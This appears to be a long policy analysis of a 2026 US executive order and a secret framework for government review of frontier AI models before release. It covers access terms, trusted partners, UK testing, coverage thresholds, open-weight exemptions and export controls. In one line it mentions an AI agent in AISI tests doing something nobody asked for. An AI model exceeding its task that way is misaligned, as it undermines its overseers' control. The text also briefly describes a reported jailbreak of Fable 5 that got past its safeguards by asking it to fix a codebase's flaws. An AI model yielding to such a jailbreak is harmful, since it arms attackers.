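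The case for the Treasury is that banks are obvious targets and it knows them well. But a flaw in widely used software also affects hospitals and utilities, which CISA already works with. The objection failed, and the signed order published in the Federal Register still gives the Treasury the lead on the clearinghouse. The August framework also went against the idea of a single technical tester. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that officials from various parts of the administration take part in reviews, with no one office in charge.

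### Confidentiality and the August framework's terms

The June order makes access subject to "appropriate" protections and leaves the details to the framework. Confidentiality terms would stop officials from telling a rival of Northfield what its model can do. Cybersecurity terms would cover the computers testers use to access the model, and insider-risk terms would cover the testers themselves, through background checks or limits on who may log in. Intellectual-property terms would stop an agency from passing Northfield's methods to another contractor. Limits on use could prevent an agency that is supposed to be testing the model from using it for its own operations.

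The order gives developers no way to enforce any of this, because Section 5 states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. If an official leaked Northfield's test results, the company would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law, such as the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. Developers therefore have a reason to bargain over the written terms of access even when they don't object to the testing.

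Public knowledge of the framework's terms comes from people briefed at the White House meetings of August 4. Axios reports that models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Secure storage lowers the risk of theft, and logs help investigators trace a leak. It isn't clear from the report whether the government or the company would own these environments. If the government hosts the models, developers would be handing over far more than they have described giving CAISI.

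Employees would also have limited access to the model during the 30-day review, but Axios doesn't specify whose employees. If it means officials, the limit protects the developer. If it means the developer's own staff, the review becomes more disruptive, because a company that writes much of its code with its newest model would have to use an older one for a month. The usual reply to complaints about delay is that work on the next model can continue in the meantime, but that may no longer hold under such a limit, which the June order doesn't contain.

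Companies that the White House didn't invite to the meetings couldn't read the terms. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that only big companies had read it. Secrecy makes more sense for the test questions, which the order classifies, than for the terms about logs and storage, which a smaller developer would need to know before deciding whether to take part.

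### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

The officials' advice to submit models close to release works well when a company launches a model within weeks of finishing it. Suppose instead that Northfield finishes training a model in January and finds that the model can break into most corporate networks. The company's engineers spend the spring and summer using it to write code and help build its successor. Northfield gives the government access on September 1, a month before the planned release to partners.

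By then the model has been in use for more than seven months. In that time a foreign intelligence service could have stolen the parameters, an employee could have used the model to attack someone, or an agent running on it could have done something nobody asked for, as happened in AISI's tests. A review in September comes too late to prevent any of this. If Northfield keeps using the model internally but never releases it, the 30 days never start, because there is no release date to count back from. If the limit on employees applies to the company's own staff, it would bind them in September, after months in which they could use the model freely.

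Northfield could have asked earlier whether the model was covered, but the order doesn't require it to, and the answer would have settled only that question. CAISI's agreements go further, since its evaluations have included unreleased models. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that both governments' testers had access to its systems "at various stages of model development". Limiting access to near-release versions would remove the earlier access that the voluntary system already provided.

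Having developers submit a model close to launch makes sense if the aim is to give defenders a head start before the public gets it, but works poorly for dangers that start when the company's own staff begin using the model. Officials could deal with those dangers by asking for a first review when a developer's own tests show a dangerous ability, and a second near launch. Developers could fairly object that early versions change every few weeks, that many never become products, and that each handover is another chance for a leak. A high threshold for the early review would address most of these objections, but officials would be relying on the developer's tests to trigger it.

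### Why companies want to be trusted partners

Trusted partners get the model before their competitors do. If Northfield gives its model to one of two rival security firms, that firm can use the head start to find flaws in its customers' software and then advertise what it found. A bank with early access can repair its systems before criminals get the same tool. The developer benefits as well, because a company that builds its work around the model during the head start is likely to be a paying customer at launch.

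Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order doesn't define "other trusted partners", so lobbying over the list can start with who is eligible. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that the government may ask partners for sensitive information and continuing collaboration.

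If developers alone choose who gets early access, they may favour their best customers. When OpenAI named 17 companies that had joined its cyber-defence effort, eight were banks or other financial firms, and most of the rest sold security or computing products. None was a hospital or a utility, although the list may not have been complete. The June order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better tools. A government that helped choose who gets early access could include them.

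The government could also deny early access to its critics. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told WinBuzzer (*New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access*, 2026) that the arrangement could open the door to "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". Without published criteria, a company that was left out would struggle to show that politics was the reason.

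### Project Glasswing, Daybreak and the White House

Before the order, developers decided who got early access. Anthropic offered Mythos to around 40 companies and organisations through Project Glasswing, at least two of them in the federal government, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). In April, OpenAI planned instead to make one version of its model widely available with strong safeguards, and to give defenders a more permissive version through a programme called Trusted Access. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that this would give access to more organisations, such as local water utilities.

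Anthropic's approach kept the model away from attackers but also from most defenders. OpenAI's would reach more defenders, as long as attackers couldn't break the safeguards on the public version. Anthropic later moved toward OpenAI's approach. Ticong explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but vetted researchers can use Mythos for work that Fable, the public version, blocks.

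CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported on July 17 that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had its own consortium, Daybreak, and both companies had often given places in these groups to major business customers. One person told CNBC that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future rollouts. The same week, the administration launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, which a source expected to put the White House in charge of approving access.

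That would go well beyond the order. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, and developers and the government choose partners together. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The denial and the report can both be narrowly true, since a company may have no legal duty to ask and still ask every time. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, and that Altman told employees this was "not our preferred long term model". The claim about approval of every partner is weaker because it rests on anonymous sources. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) repeats it from CNBC, so it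 isn't a second confirmation. However, the claim fits Anthropic's later conduct. When the company launched Mythos 5.1 for American organisations only, it wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access, as quoted in The Next Web's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

### Testing by allied governments

In May, the tech industry source who questioned the Treasury's role also told Axios that companies didn't know whether giving Washington a model for up to 90 days would prevent them from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. The June order didn't settle this. If the British institute counts as a "trusted partner", it has to wait until the American period ends; otherwise, nothing in the order governs when it may have the model. The reported terms of the August framework left open whether any foreign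 government could qualify.

Businesses abroad faced the same uncertainty. Anthropic had planned to extend Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and it resumed work on the expansion with the administration after export controls on its models ended on June 30. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access.

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until the United States had tested them. According to The Next Web, Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had launched on September 22. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety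 review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, which led to fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models.

A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted American systems secure before partners got the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". AISI had nevertheless tested Mythos 5, which was also restricted to selected American organisations. The policy may therefore have been to put the United States first, not to exclude Britain. Even then, if American testers use the full 30 days and the public launch follows at once, Britain has no time left to test the model before release.

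Getting access first lets American agencies patch their systems before anyone abroad can use the model. But British and American hospitals run much of the same software, so a flaw that testers find in London is worth fixing in both countries. Developers also lose a good tester when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has to wait. During 2025 AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to changes in its products.

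The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers can again give Britain early access without going against Washington's wishes, but they aren't required to. No published rule prevents the White House from making the same request before the next launch.

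## Which models are covered

A company can ignore the terms on the 30 days, trusted partners and secure storage if its model falls outside the government's definition of a covered model. Developers therefore have as much reason to argue over the definition as over those terms.

### Four ways to draw the line

Computing power is the easiest thing to count. Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication during training. A common estimate multiplies a model's parameters by the tokens (word fragments) in its training text, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above that line. With 200 billion parameters and the same text, the figure is 2.4 × 10²⁵, well below it. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each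 token, and only those count.)

A developer knows roughly what this number will be before training starts, so it could notify a government months ahead. The threshold covers the biggest spenders, such as OpenAI, Google and xAI, even when a model turns out to be bad at hacking. It favours companies that train cheaply, including those that use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another, usually larger one. A company that trained another developer's finished model a little further for hacking would also stay under the threshold if only its own training counted.

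A threshold based on tested capabilities tracks danger more closely. It covers the developers that lead in the tested skill, which in spring 2026 were Anthropic and OpenAI, and exempts a company whose model cost just as much but is poor at hacking. But nobody knows a model's score until the model exists, which leaves less time for advance notice.

Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, usually based on revenue, though California's law combines revenue with computing power. Such exemptions help start-ups, while Google and Microsoft are too large to qualify, whatever they build. An exemption makes sense where compliance is expensive, because a legal team takes a bigger share of a small company's income. But a model that can break into a hospital's computers is just as dangerous when a start-up built it.

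Officials can also treat open-weight models differently from closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it, while customers use a closed model through a service that its developer controls. Exempting open models helps the companies that release them and Nvidia, which sells chips to the people who run them. The burden of review then falls only on companies that mainly sell closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

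Four invented models show how much the choice matters:

| Model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Passes a hacking test | Developer earns over $500 million | Passes the test and is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield's closed flagship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A start-up's closed hacking tool, built on a free model | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A large company's open flagship | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
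| A large company's customer-service model | No | No | Yes | No |

The first three could all help an attacker, and only the plain hacking test catches all three without also catching the fourth.

### A secret test, with the NSA in charge

The June order uses a hacking test of this kind. It gives no passing score or example task, and Breaking Defense (2026) noted on the day of the signing that the order doesn't explain how the NSA will define a covered model. The order also doesn't define "frontier model". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) took a definition from the Director of National Intelligence's guidance in its summary of the order.

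The order requires the agencies to build a benchmark but doesn't require companies to submit anything to it. The NSA can test any model that is already on sale or free to download, but it can test an unreleased one only if the developer provides it. A company that doesn't join the framework can therefore avoid the test before release, which is when the framework is supposed to be useful. Breaking Defense is thus only partly right that there is "no opting-out of the NSA oversight" for developers who choose not to join.

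There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a list of the tasks that worry the NSA would also interest attackers. But the threshold is classified too. Northfield can run its own hacking tests, but unless officials share the threshold, it can't tell which results would exceed it.

The same test can give different results depending on how it is run. One version of Mythos completed the simulated attack Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with that success rate would pass about 30% of the time if the NSA allowed one attempt, but about 97% of the time if it allowed ten and counted any success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the money testers spend on each run can all change whether a model is covered. A developer whose staff hold security clearances may be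 able to discuss these choices with officials, which a company without cleared staff can't do.

Some in Congress object to letting an intelligence agency make the decision at all. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

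### The reported August definition

The August framework seems to define covered models differently. People briefed on it told Axios that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Nolan's source confirmed that officials did not clearly define the last two terms. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*) that nobody has a great understanding of what will put a model "in the penalty box".

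"State-of-the-art" normally describes a model's rank among its rivals. Suppose Northfield's model is the best in the world at hacking in September, and a competitor matches it the following March, when Northfield already has a better one. The competitor's model can do everything that made Northfield's worth reviewing, but it is not state-of-the-art. A definition based on a fixed score would cover both. The relative definition is easier to defend if hospitals and banks have used the six months to patch their systems. It also keeps the number of reviews down and benefits companies that follow close behind the leaders.

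"National security risk" could be broader than the order's test and cover the pathogen-designing model that the order leaves out. Officials may instead mean any model that exceeds the NSA's classified threshold, in which case the loose wording matters less to companies that know the threshold. It is unclear from public accounts which reading is right.

"Closed-source" is the clearest of the three terms and the only one with no basis in the order, which covers "AI models" however developers distribute them. Officials added the closed-source limit within two months of the signing.

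### Why open-weight models are the hard case

If something goes wrong after release, a developer can withdraw a closed model or add a filter to it, but can't do either to copies of an open model that people have downloaded. Review before release is therefore worth more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability, yet the framework exempts the open one. According to Axios, it also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. But Mitchell reported the next day that officials had told companies they were considering adding open models later.

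The White House didn't explain the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested two likely reasons: anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, so reviewing them would achieve little, and the administration wants American companies to build more open models to compete with cheap Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had said in an interview that the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source".

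The point about safeguards is true, but it shows only that testing an open model's filters is mostly a waste of time. Testers could still measure what the model does without filters, and the government could still warn hospitals and give defenders a head start, which is the purpose of the June order. The wish for more American open models explains the exemption better, because a month's wait would give companies another reason not to release their weights.

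The line between open and closed models is also hard to apply before release, when only the developer has the weights. At that stage, the difference depends on what the developer plans to do, and the plan can change. Northfield could say it would publish a model's weights, skip the review, and then sell the model as a closed service. The reported terms don't show what officials would do in that case.

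### What companies asked for

Proposals to restrict open models predate the June order. In a 2024 report, the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, considered several, including staged release and requiring an agency to approve a model's licence before its weights are released. It recommended monitoring the risks instead. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* also points to repeated bipartisan proposals in Congress to allow open release only for low-risk frontier models, and to lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic for developers to be licensed. Open-weight companies had reason to fear that a review system would target them.

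The pressure grew in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that could compete with Anthropic's Fable 5 in some coding tests. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5 and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model (Fortune, 2026). As Washington debated restrictions, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24. The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and developers of open models such as Mistral, Reflection and Arcee AI.

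The signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted policymakers to treat distillation as an ordinary technique and deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws and contracts. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

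None of this mentions review before release. The August exemption suits the signatories, but the letter doesn't show that they requested it. Nvidia came closer to addressing such review three days later, when it launched an alliance for the security of open models. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026) reported that the company called for openness together with "strong safeguards" and "rigorous evaluation", but it is unclear whether the government would do the evaluating.

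Nearly 200 start-ups, with Y Combinator among the signatories, asked the administration to use targeted safeguards instead of banning Chinese open models, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The start-ups build products on these models and would have to pay more for a replacement.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that a company's business helps predict its position. Nvidia benefits from every additional model, whoever makes it, while OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to models that only they hold. This pattern fits Nvidia better than OpenAI, which had signed Microsoft's copy of the letter by August 3, along with Google, Amazon and more than 260 others. OpenAI and Google have both released some open models, and the letter is too general to commit its signatories to much.

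Anthropic isn't on that list. In its own statement, it denied seeking a ban on open weights and asked for safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". Its main example was biology, where an attacker with a capable model might make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing a defence takes years. The position suits Anthropic commercially, since open rivals would face the same review that it already does, but that is no reason to dismiss the argument, which applies to any model that can't be withdrawn after release.

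### Exempt companies that would rather be included

Exemption spares open-weight developers the wait and paperwork that the leading developers face, but some told Nolan they feared customers would move to "government-approved" closed models. Companies that work with open weights were also unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily, or what a review would mean for them if they did.

Suppose a bank is choosing between Northfield's closed model and an open one. Its security officer knows that federal testers spent a month with Northfield's model and never looked at the other. This shows little, because the June order sets no standard that a model must pass, but the officer may still prefer Northfield's because that choice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. Open developers' losses would depend on how many customers think this way, and nobody has published evidence of customers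 switching. An optional review for open models would answer the complaint without forcing a delay on any developer.

### The Chinese models

Critics also point out that the framework leaves out the models that most worry policymakers in Washington, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

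Chinese models already have many American users, but sources differ on what the usual figure of about 80% measures. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) said that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. A July 29 letter from Senator Cotton's office cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. The second claim is much broader, because many start-ups use only closed models, and it may be a loose version of the first.

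Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy replied that a voluntary framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. He has a point, because American companies cooperate partly to stay on good terms with their government. That motive gives Moonshot no reason to hand over a model a month early. Adding open models to the framework would have slowed only the developers who chose to cooperate, most of them American.

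The government has other ways to deal with Chinese models. According to Axios, officials had considered making American companies that host the models liable for security breaches, and putting the models' developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. They had also discussed an official warning against using the models. The NSA's benchmark could help with such a warning, since testers can download an open model the day it comes out and measure it without anyone's cooperation. The results would come too late to give defenders a head start, but a hospital, for example, would at least know what capabilities attackers had.

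### Whether secrecy favours large developers

On September 9, 2026, 28 organisations, none of them an AI developer, asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the other signatories included groups as different as Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might withhold some parts for security, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly so that Congress could use them in writing its own rules.

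They also argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and enable regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Combined with the complaints of smaller companies, the argument has these steps:

1. A developer needs to know the criteria and terms to plan a release or to decide whether to take part.
2. Only companies that officials have briefed know them.
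3. Most of those companies are large.
4. Taking part brings in business, because customers trust a model that the government has reviewed.
5. Secrecy therefore moves customers towards the largest developers.

The claim that companies need to know more about the review is well supported. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not opt in because they knew too little about the review. Not knowing probably does little harm to a company far behind the frontier, whose models are unlikely to qualify, but it does more harm to a company that is a year behind and has to decide now whether its next model should be open or closed.

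The evidence also supports the claim that only briefed companies know the terms. Officials planned to give details only to companies in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The June order lets an outside company ask whether its own model qualifies, but the company would have to ask without having read the procedure.

Accounts of who was briefed conflict somewhat. A White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. The other known participants, including Meta, Nvidia and, according to Fortune (2026), Microsoft, are large companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also commented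 on a draft before the deadline, an advantage that publishing the final text wouldn't undo.

The claim about customers is the weak step in the argument because it rests on a prediction. Coverage also has drawbacks that weigh against that prediction, including up to 30 days of review and limits on who may use the model during that time. Large developers do have better information than their smaller rivals, and that alone is a fair reason to publish, but it is unproven that this has won them any business.

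### The reasons for not publishing

The administration has offered little explanation. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and the White House official who spoke to Axios didn't claim otherwise. The official's only comment on unclassified material was "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell reported two further defences, national security and the fact that the document was still changing. The White House didn't respond when Semafor asked for the reasons.

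National security probably justifies hiding the threshold as well as the test questions, because a developer that knew the exact score could keep its model just below it. It doesn't justify hiding the procedure, and the policy analyst Neil Chilson told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The other defence is weaker, because agencies often publish documents and revise them later. A company planning a launch would rather have a document that carries a date and may change than no document.

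Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation and the nonprofit Protect Democracy have each requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. Hammond filed in August, arguing that a final agency decision of this kind is a "textbook" public record. Protect Democracy sued in early September to enforce its request, which also covers the legal authority behind the framework.

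Officials told companies on August 4 that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework. The text was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner listed which models it covers among the open questions. No later report of its release has emerged, so it was probably still unpublished in early December.

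## Voluntary review, mandatory review and licensing

The June order calls its review voluntary, so a developer whose model meets the definition may decline. How freely it can do so depends on what officials can do to the company under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one such law against Anthropic.

### Four arrangements

Suppose that Northfield, the invented developer, has a model ready for release on October 1.

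Under purely voluntary review, the government asks to test the model and Northfield can refuse. If it does, the company loses whatever the testers would have told it and perhaps some goodwill.

Officials can also back the same offer with pressure, which is how a de facto licence arises. They do not need to make an explicit threat if Northfield's managers have seen a competitor pressured in the same way.

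Under a duty to notify, Northfield must report the model, and perhaps its own test results, or face a penalty. Once it has reported, it can release the model. Biden's 2023 executive order imposed such a duty for the largest models under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry.

Under a licence, the release itself is illegal until an agency agrees to it.

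| Arrangement | Northfield refuses to take part | Officials have not replied by October 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary offer | No consequence | Northfield releases |
| Voluntary offer with pressure | Legal, but possibly costly | Northfield releases at its own risk, or waits |
| Duty to notify | Penalty | Northfield releases, if it has reported |
| Licence | Release is illegal | Northfield must wait |

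The last column shows why developers care so much about licensing. An understaffed licensing agency can hold up a launch just by being slow, whereas if developers only have to notify the government, a launch goes ahead unless an official acts to stop it. Pressure to take part in a voluntary system can have the same effect as a licensing requirement if the company is too nervous to launch without a reply. A developer could therefore reasonably prefer mandatory notification to a voluntary system backed by pressure. It might even prefer licensing, because licensing statutes usually set a standard and a deadline and provide a right of appeal.

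### What the no-licensing clause can prevent

Clause (c) of section 3 of the June order, which concerns mandatory licensing, limits only the authority agencies can claim under that section. Ropes & Gray quote it as beginning "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize". *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, a note by the law firm K&L Gates, describes the clause more broadly, as an "explicit prohibition" on mandatory licensing.

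If, for example, the Treasury cited section 3 as its authority for a rule that no covered model may go on sale until it has gone through the 30-day period, Northfield's lawyers would point to clause (c). They should win even without the clause, since the order cites no statute that would support such a rule. The clause is probably more useful in meetings than in court. A developer can quote it to an official who is pushing too hard, and an official who wants to compel developers has to find another legal basis or persuade the president to sign a new order.

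The clause doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law, or an agency from making early access a condition of a federal contract, since a company can turn down the contract. It doesn't mention a duty to notify, although section 3 doesn't authorize one either. It also doesn't apply to requests, however forcefully officials make them. Because of section 5, Northfield couldn't sue to enforce the clause.

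Ropes & Gray thought the clause reinforced the administration's commitment to a voluntary approach, but the title of its note includes the phrase "mandatory implications".

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a US government directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

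Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although the export directive didn't require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Fortune (2026) reported the shutdown that night. It withdrew a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use.

#### The evidence

According to Anthropic, the letter contained no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and that it essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic looked at a demonstration and found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a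 jailbreak. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, traces the directive to Amazon, which reportedly told officials about the method.

Anthropic also argued more broadly that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could keep a frontier model on the market. It had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for now, and that it aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop and to catch the ones that worked.

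That argument holds if the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic described. The company had a strong incentive to play it down, and the government published neither the letter nor its own account of the danger, so outsiders have heard only Anthropic's side. Officials may also have known something they couldn't share. Still, Anthropic's description was specific enough that the government could have contradicted it. The controls ended within three weeks after the company tightened its filters, which suggests the problem was fixable but doesn't show how serious it was.

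#### The legal basis

The likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The act is the Commerce Department's main authority over "dual-use" exports, goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers call these notices "is-informed" letters. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers.

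The Anthropic directive covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented. It could apply to foreigners inside the United States because export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their own countries, known as a "deemed export".

If Just Security is right about the legal basis, Commerce used a power that concerns weapons of mass destruction, although the concern Anthropic heard about was hacking. Commerce may have had a theory connecting the two, or may have relied on a different provision. No court has tested the question. The 2018 act also exempts decisions under it from the general statute that companies use to challenge agencies. Anthropic, which complied the same evening, would therefore have been left mainly with constitutional claims or the argument that the department had exceeded its powers.

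#### How the controls ended

On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a licence was "no longer required" to export Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which also mentions deemed exports. The phrase implies that for 18 days Anthropic had needed a licence under a statute to serve anyone who wasn't American. People debating whether the United States has a "de facto" licence tend to overlook this legal requirement.

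Coleman reports that by the end of June Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with officials on protocols and strengthen Fable 5's filters against dangerous cyber work. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Mythos 5 returned only to some American organisations in Project Glasswing, even though Lutnick's letter had lifted the licence requirement for both models. That requirement therefore can't explain why Mythos 5 stayed restricted from July 1 onwards. Anthropic had always limited the model to vetted partners, and it may also have had an understanding with officials about who those partners would be.

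### The request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of releasing it publicly on June 26. Coleman dates the public release to July 9, a 13-day delay.

Neither the company nor the government has cited a legal order requiring this delay. The August framework didn't exist yet, and the June order only allows officials to make requests. Altman's comments in public and to employees show that the company agreed reluctantly.

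The two episodes had similar results for customers, but a request is much easier for officials to make. Officials need no statute or finding and don't have to put the request in writing, whereas the directive to Anthropic had a date, a sender and an end. A company that agrees to a request also has nothing to challenge in court.

### Will a voluntary review become compulsory?

Some lawyers had already warned in June, in Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, that taking part in the framework might prove "closer to de facto mandatory", because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

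The prediction assumes that officials have powers they could use against a developer and are willing to use them. It also assumes that using those powers would harm the developer more than the review would, and that developers would respond by submitting their models and waiting for approval.

The June directive showed that Commerce has such a power, at least as long as nobody challenges it. If a company obeys an order within hours, the order takes effect whether or not a court would have upheld it.

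It is less clear what the directive shows about developers' willingness to take part in reviews. Officials used the power against Anthropic, which had already cooperated. The company says that in the weeks before launch it worked with the American government, the UK AI Security Institute and others, who together with its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no finished framework to refuse, so the directive wasn't a penalty for staying out of a review, which is what the Mondaq note had in mind. But it did show that taking part gives a developer no protection afterwards. A developer could conclude that review is pointless, or that it should get explicit approval before launching anything. OpenAI's behaviour two weeks later looks more like the second.

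The assumption about cost is the easiest to defend. A day of withdrawal is worse than a day of delay before launch because it breaks products that customers have already built on the model. If it costs Northfield three times as much, an 18-day withdrawal is as bad as 54 days of delay. A review that delays the launch by 10 days is then worth it if it lowers the chance of a withdrawal by at least about 19 percentage points (10 ÷ 54). If the review runs alongside Northfield's own checks and adds no delay, almost any reduction in the risk is enough.

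Developers have mostly cooperated, as the argument predicts. By late July, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reading the draft framework, and no large American developer is known to have refused a review and launched anyway. The most informative case would be a company that refuses, but nobody has yet seen what happens to one. Companies also have other reasons to cooperate. They get free testing from people who know about real attacks, and they had worked with CAISI for almost two years before anyone restricted a model.

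The review has stayed legally voluntary. Six months after the June order, neither Congress nor any agency had required it, and Trump said in September that AI companies should police themselves.

### The White House's denial and the de facto licence

The title of an October article by Conner refers to the administration's "New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", and the Center for American Progress makes the same claim. The White House's position, as an official told CNBC in July, is that the government doesn't approve releases and the companies alone decide on them.

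The official and the critics are partly talking about different things. The official was describing who has the legal right to decide, and that description was accurate after June 30. The critics are describing what happens when the government objects. To show that a de facto licence exists, they need a case in which a developer wanted to release a model, officials asked it to wait, and it waited because it feared the consequences. GPT-5.6 clearly meets the first two conditions. The third is an inference, but a fair one, since a direct competitor had lost its best model because of a government letter two weeks before and Altman disliked the outcome.

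"De facto licence" is a reasonable description of how Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models were treated in June and July, but it is harder to apply to what has happened since. The August framework leaves out open-weight models and probably many ordinary closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic also launched several models in September without any reported delay on the scale of June's, although officials asked them to make British testers wait. The system may have moved closer to the voluntary review it is on paper, or the companies may have become better at getting clearance in advance, and outsiders could not tell which.

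### Why companies asked for a fixed procedure

In its protest on June 12, Anthropic repeated that it wanted the government to have the power to stop unsafe releases, provided that Congress set a procedure for using that power that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

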